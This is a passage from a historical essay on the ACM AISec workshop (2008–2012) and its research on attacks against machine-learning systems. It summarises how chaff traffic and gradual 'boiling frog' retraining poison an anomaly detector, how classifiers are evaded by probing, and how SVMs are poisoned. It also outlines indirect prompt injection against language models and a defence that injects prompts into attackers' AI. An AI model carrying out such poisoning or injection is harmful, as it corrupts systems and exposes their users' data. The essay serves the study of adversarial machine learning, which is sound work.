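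The attacker wanted to flood a target later without setting off the alarm, which makes this an integrity attack. During training, the attacker sent extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route to make the volume there vary more. The detector then learned to treat large swings on that route as normal. An attacker who could see only the traffic where the chaff entered the network raised the detector's miss rate from 3.67% to 28% with chaff that increased average link traffic by 10%.

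A more patient attacker could start small and add more chaff each week. The group called this "boiling frog" poisoning and tried weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. It retrained the detector every week, after removing whatever the previous version had flagged. The 5% and 15% schedules led to many more misses within a few weeks, while the slower ones took much longer but were harder to notice.

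As a defence, the researchers built Antidote, which replaces variance with a measure that extreme values hardly affect. For example, the volumes 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 have a standard deviation of about 20, almost entirely because of the 60, but their median distance from the median is only 1. An attacker who controls a few measurements can therefore do much less to change the detector's definition of normal.

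The defences against evasion were weaker. An attacker can send test messages to a classifier, see which ones get through, and search for the smallest change that gets a blocked message past it. The group proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, this search takes a manageable number of tests and doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier. In practice, a spammer has to turn each test into a real email, and a number that is manageable in theory may be too many to send. Even so, Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence.

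The 2011 programme also included a short position paper, *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, in which Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) observed that traditional learning methods assume errors in the data are innocent. They added deliberate corruption to the mathematical description of learning and derived a new criterion for how well a classifier withstands it. A general criterion could in principle help a designer compare classifiers before anyone attacks them, whereas the Berkeley case studies had dealt with one system at a time.

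### From missing topic to first on the list

The fifteen topics in the 2008 call for papers did not include attacks on learning systems. The 2012 call listed eighteen topics, starting with adversarial learning, robust statistics and online learning (ACM, 2012). Antidote drew on robust statistics, and online learning lets an intruder shift a detector's centre. Eleven of the 2008 topics remained, including spam, malware and CAPTCHAs. Insider threats, inference control and user experience no longer appeared, and fraud became an example under anomalous behaviour. The two lists don't show which year adversarial learning was added.

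The subject took up less of the workshop than the new order suggests. Judging by titles and summaries, only three of the 29 papers accepted in 2008, 2009 and 2011 were mainly about attacks on learning systems, not counting the invited paper. In the introduction to the 2012 call, the organisers still asked for research on using AI in security and privacy. The change probably had more to do with who ran the workshop than with the number of papers. Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein, two of the three programme chairs in 2012, had co-written both the 2008 position paper and the invited paper.

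### Did the workshop cause the change?

Most of the research would probably have happened without AISec. Dalvi and colleagues had published their game in 2004, and the Berkeley classification dates from 2006. The Berkeley group submitted a long journal article, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), in April 2008, six months before the first workshop. The group presented the spam attack, the network attack and the evasion proofs at other meetings. Kloft and Laskov presented a preliminary version of their longer analysis at a conference on AI and statistics.

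The best-known result to follow, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), also appeared elsewhere, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The researchers started with one extra training example and moved it, step by step, in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors. On handwritten digits, a single example raised the error rate to between 15% and 20%, according to a later survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The attacker had to know the learning algorithm and the training data.

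The same three people had written the AISec position paper a year earlier, but the workshop does not seem to have brought them together. Nelson had moved by 2011 to the University of Tübingen, where Laskov worked, and the two groups had been in contact before then. Laskov had helped run the NIPS workshop on the subject in 2007 and was an editor of the journal issue that included the Berkeley article. Biggio and colleagues took the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks from that article when they introduced their attack. For earlier poisoning research they cited papers from other meetings.

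AISec gave the subject a regular place at a major security conference, and Tygar's keynote led directly to the invited paper, which collected results from several fields. But the workshop mostly recorded and spread research that people were already doing elsewhere.

### What became of the classification

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide with the same main title as the Berkeley paper. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Availability, integrity and privacy are still main headings. The guide replaces the earlier category of influence with a division by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion afterwards. Specificity is still reflected in the separate entry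 for targeted poisoning.

NIST may have taken its headings from Berkeley, but both groups could have started from confidentiality, integrity and availability, which had been the standard goals of computer security for decades.

Systems that generate text and images have made the categories harder to keep apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity and privacy, because the hidden instructions might disable the system, corrupt its answers or make it leak data. In the terms used in 2011, it would be an exploratory attack, because it doesn't change the training data. They also added headings for supply-chain attacks, which reach a system through the data, models or software that its developer gets from others, and for misuse, which applies only to generative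 systems and covers users who get around a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output. The Berkeley scheme had no category for misuse, because a spam filter produces no comparable output.

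## How did AISec become an annual event?

The workshop met every autumn from 2008 and soon settled at about ten papers a year. The dates and places below come from dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*. The submission figures come from ACM (2009), except those for 2011, which come from Rubinstein's foreword that year.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Submitted | Accepted |
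|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2008 | Alexandria, Virginia | Dirk Balfanz, Jessica Staddon | 20 | 9 |
| 9 November 2009 | Chicago | Dirk Balfanz, Jessica Staddon | 24 | 10 |
| 8 October 2010 | Chicago | Rachel Greenstadt | 15 | 10 |
| 21 October 2011 | Chicago | Alvaro Cárdenas, Rachel Greenstadt, Benjamin Rubinstein | 18 | 10 |
| 19 October 2012 | Raleigh, North Carolina | Alvaro Cárdenas, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein | 24 | 10 |

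Over its first five years, the workshop accepted 49 of 101 submissions. Submissions showed no clear growth, with 24 in both 2009 and 2012. The number of accepted papers hardly changed, so the acceptance rate ranged from 42% in the years with 24 submissions to 67% in the year with 15. The organisers probably had room for about ten papers in a day and filled it. Submissions later rose to 25 in 2015 and 38 in 2016.

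### A new proposal every year

CCS did not give workshops a permanent place. Organisers had to propose theirs again each year, under rules that CCS published in the winter. According to ACM CCS's *Call for Workshops* (2009), a workshop had to last a full day, and its papers would appear online in the ACM Digital Library under their own ISBN. The proposal for a new workshop had to include:

- a title and a draft call for papers
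- a justification, with the expected benefits to the CCS community
- the planned activities
- the expected attendance, number of submissions and acceptance rate
- the programme chairs, with a paragraph on each organiser's experience

Returning workshops had to include in their proposals how many papers they had received and accepted at their last meeting, and roughly how many people had come (Kruegel, 2010, in *ACM CCS 2010*). The CCS Steering Committee reviewed all the proposals, old and new. AISec's organisers could therefore report 24 submissions when they applied for 2010, but only 15 when they applied for 2011. The rules were the same for 2011 (Westphall and Gu, 2011, in *ACM CCS'11*), and the committee let the workshop continue.

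The committee judged whether a topic was coherent and within computer and communications security, whether the workshop would probably attract many people, and whether it was new compared with other meetings, especially other CCS workshops. CCS advised applicants that one of the best ways to show likely interest was to recruit strong researchers to the programme committee before applying. The required standard for a topic changed from "worthwhile" in 2009 to "important" and "of high interest in the community" in 2010.

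AISec might have had trouble standing out in 2009. Kruegel (2009), in *Call For Papers*, announced thirteen workshops for that year's CCS, including one on data mining for fraud detection, although fraud had been on AISec's own topic list. Two years later there were seven workshops, according to InfoSec News' *Pre-Conference and Post-Conference Workshops* (2011), a notice on a security mailing list. Only six of the thirteen from 2009 remained, including AISec but not the fraud workshop. Some of the missing workshops may have moved to other conferences, but a place at CCS one year did not guarantee one two years later.

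### What changed in the programme

CCS set the workshop's length, but the organisers could choose what to put in the day. They took both research papers and position papers throughout, in varying proportions. In 2009, seven of the ten papers were in sessions for position papers. One argued that CAPTCHAs might be near the end of their useful life and proposed another way to limit access to web resources. Two others dealt with privacy on social networks. In 2011, there were seven research papers and three position papers. The 2012 organisers still invited position papers but no longer had a session for them.

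AISec also had invited talks in most years. The first workshop had two, ACM's contents for 2009 list none, and each of the next three workshops had one. J. D. Tygar spoke in 2010 and Dawn Song, also of Berkeley, in 2011. Song's research used machine learning both to expose weaknesses in real systems and to build defences. Guofei Gu of Texas A&M University spoke in 2012, and dblp lists his talk as being about detecting and analysing malicious social networks.

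The 2011 proceedings were the fullest of the five. They contained ten accepted papers, an invited paper based on Tygar's talk, and five two-page posters, according to dblp's *4th AISec@CCS 2011* (2011). Two of the posters were about CAPTCHAs. Another, by Anshuman Singh and three colleagues, was about classifiers for use against an adversary. The 2012 proceedings had no posters, but Singh and two of those colleagues contributed a full paper on how malware families change over time.

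The 2012 organisers introduced a category for systematization of knowledge. In the call from ACM, they asked for papers that would "distill" what AI or machine learning had contributed to a series of published security papers. None of the ten titles that year includes the label, so it is unclear whether anyone submitted such a paper. The organisers allowed ten pages for every kind of paper, plus references and appendices, and did not require authors to hide their names. Zannone (2012), in *AISec 2012*, circulated the call on 3 May. Papers were due on 16 July, and authors were to receive decisions four weeks later.

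The workshop's day also changed. It met on the Monday of the conference in 2008 and 2009, then moved to the Friday from 2010 to 2012. In 2010 that was the last day of the conference, which ran from 4 to 8 October according to ACM CCS (2010). In 2012 AISec shared the Friday with workshops on cloud computing and on smartphones. It's hard to say whether the move helped. Some people leave before the last day of a conference, but those who stay have had all week to hear about the workshop. The move probably had more to do with CCS's timetable than with AISec's standing, since AISec was back on the Monday in 2013.

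### From founders to former authors

Balfanz and Staddon organised the first two meetings. Rachel Greenstadt of Drexel University then edited the 2010 proceedings alone, according to dblp's *3rd AISec 2010* (2010). Greenstadt and two of the next three organisers had been authors at the first workshop, Greenstadt with the position paper on "cognitive security". Benjamin Rubinstein, who joined Greenstadt in 2011, and Blaine Nelson, who replaced Greenstadt in 2012, both co-wrote the 2008 position paper on attacks against learning systems, which had eight authors. The third, Alvaro Cárdenas, is not listed as an author in 2008, 2010 or 2011 and seems to have first taken part as an organiser.

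The organisers all changed in 2010, but at least one stayed on each year after that. Staddon also remained involved and served on the twenty-member programme committee in 2012. Robin Sommer, who had co-written the best-known criticism of machine learning for intrusion detection two years earlier, was on the same committee.

The proceedings are an unreliable guide to who ran the workshop. For 2012, dblp lists Ting Yu, V. N. Venkatakrishnan and Apu Kapadia as editors. Yu was AISec's general chair that year, and Yu and Venkatakrishnan had each served as a workshop chair for CCS as a whole, in 2010 and 2011. The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, were Cárdenas, then at Fujitsu Laboratories of America, Nelson at the University of Tübingen and Rubinstein at Microsoft Research, so the table lists them instead. It also leaves out Yan Chen, the first editor dblp lists for 2011, because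 Chen was general chair of the whole CCS conference. For the first three years, the table follows the proceedings.

### Which word comes first

The official title took longer to settle than the format. For the 2008 to 2012 meetings, dblp gives it as "Security and Artificial Intelligence", which doesn't match the order of the letters in AISec. Other records of the same meetings put AI first, including ScienceGate's *Proceedings of the 3rd ACM workshop on Artificial intelligence and security* (2010). Rubinstein welcomed readers to the "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence & Security" in a volume with the opposite order on its title page. In 2012 the organisers used the AI-first title in their call, while ACM CCS's *Post-Conference Workshops* (2012) still put security first.

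The workshop's title in the proceedings has put "artificial intelligence" before "security" since 2013, although the 2014 title mistakenly reads "Artificial Intelligent and Security Workshop". Nobody seems to have explained the change in word order. The most likely reason is that the organisers wanted the title to match the abbreviation AISec, which was already in common use.

CCS was slow to update its description of the workshop as well as its name. Its 2012 web page described AISec in the same words as its 2009 announcement, including a garbled phrase about an exchange of ideas "between these AI and Security". The page still listed insider threats and did not mention adversarial learning, which the organisers by then listed first, so anyone who knew the workshop only from the conference website would have missed its change of direction.

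### Was it the "premier venue"?

Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein (2012) called AISec "the premier venue for this particular fusion of application, algorithms, and theory" in their summary of the fifth workshop, *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2012)*. Nelson, Dimitrakakis and Shi (2013) repeated the sentence a year later in *Summary/overview for artificial intelligence and security (AISec'13)*. The claim comes from the workshop's own organisers, who can be expected to favour it, and several other meetings covered similar ground.

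SecArt, a series of workshops on "intelligent security", was the closest to AISec in purpose, as it also set out to bring AI and security researchers together. It met alongside the AI conferences ICAPS (on automated planning) in Thessaloniki in 2009, AAAI in Atlanta in 2010 and IJCAI in Barcelona in July 2011. Its topics leaned towards older branches of AI, such as knowledge representation and working out an opponent's plan from their actions. Greenstadt was on its 2011 programme committee and Pavel Laskov gave the invited talk. In their call for papers (*CfP*) in February 2011, the SecArt organisers named AISec's three meetings as earlier workshops in the same area. In May, Zemali (2011), in *IJCAI Workshop on Intelligent Security*, wrote that they were trying "to eventually merge with the AISec workshop series".

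The merger does not seem to have happened. There is no trace of a SecArt after 2011, and none of its three chairs is listed as an editor of AISec's proceedings through 2024. AISec stayed with CCS, so the AI conferences lost a regular meeting on security. AAAI started a new one, on AI for cyber security, in 2016.

PSDML, a workshop on privacy and security in data mining and machine learning, was a more serious rival, at least for papers. It met in Barcelona on 24 September 2010, two weeks before that year's AISec, as part of ECML/PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. It received 21 submissions, more than AISec did that autumn, and 11 papers appear in its proceedings, *Privacy and Security Issues in Data Mining and Machine Learning* (2011). The organisers asked for work on adversarial learning, intrusion detection, malware, spam and CAPTCHAs, as well as a great deal on privacy (ECML/PKDD,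 2010). Nelson, Rubinstein and Staddon were on the programme committee.

PSDML's deadline was 28 June, and CCS had suggested that its workshops close submissions around 2 July. PSDML did not accept papers that overlapped substantially with submissions elsewhere, so an author with one suitable paper had to choose between PSDML and AISec. This may partly explain why AISec's submissions fell to 15 in 2010, the lowest in the five years, though a single low year could easily be chance.

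AISec took on organisers from PSDML, which may be the only sense in which it merged with another event. Christos Dimitrakakis and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, who had been responsible for machine learning and security applications at PSDML, were on AISec's programme committee by 2012. Dimitrakakis helped to organise AISec in 2013, and both co-edited its proceedings for 2014 and 2015.

The third meeting was a workshop on machine learning for computer security, held from 9 to 14 September 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long meetings of invited computer scientists. Laskov, Tygar, Anthony Joseph of Berkeley and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari organised it, with Nelson as coordinator. Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants. Twelve of them were programme chairs or committee members for that year's AISec, held five weeks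 later.

These researchers held 22 invited talks and three working groups at Dagstuhl, according to *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013). They discussed why security practitioners were uneasy about using machine learning, and concluded that its methods had to become easier to interpret and trust. They also asked how a human operator could guide a learner and how to measure an algorithm's security. The organisers published a report and a longer manifesto afterwards. Five or six days among invited colleagues were surely better than one day of short presentations for thinking about where the field should go, but anyone could send a paper to AISec without an invitation.

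Later writers have mostly judged AISec favorably. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) lists events that showed adversarial machine learning was well established before 2014, and introduces AISec with the words "most importantly". Biggio and Roli were hardly neutral, since Biggio was an editor of AISec's proceedings that year and Roli had been on its 2012 committee. *SoK* (Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad, 2016), a survey from the company Instart Logic, is better evidence. It calls AISec "a dedicated venue at a top-level security conference" and notes that the workshop had continued every year. In its timeline, two related series at KDD, the main data-mining conference, had met only twice each.

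It is fair to call AISec the "premier" meeting in the sense that researchers could count on it. By the end of 2012 it had met five times in five years at the same conference, always with published proceedings, and none of these other meetings could match that. "Premier" is too strong if it means the biggest meeting, given PSDML's numbers in 2010, or the one with the deepest discussion.

The nineteenth AISec took place in The Hague on 15 November 2026. According to AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), the morning had 15 papers on using AI for security and privacy, and the afternoon had 24 on the security and privacy of AI itself. All 39 papers had posters, and eight also had ten-minute talks. Kobe Sauwens and three colleagues won the prize for the security of AI with a study of data leaks from guardrails and from automated tools for getting around a model's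 restrictions. Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese won the prize for AI in security with a defence against hackers who use language models. The defence uses prompt injection, a method of attacking AI systems, against the attacker's own AI.
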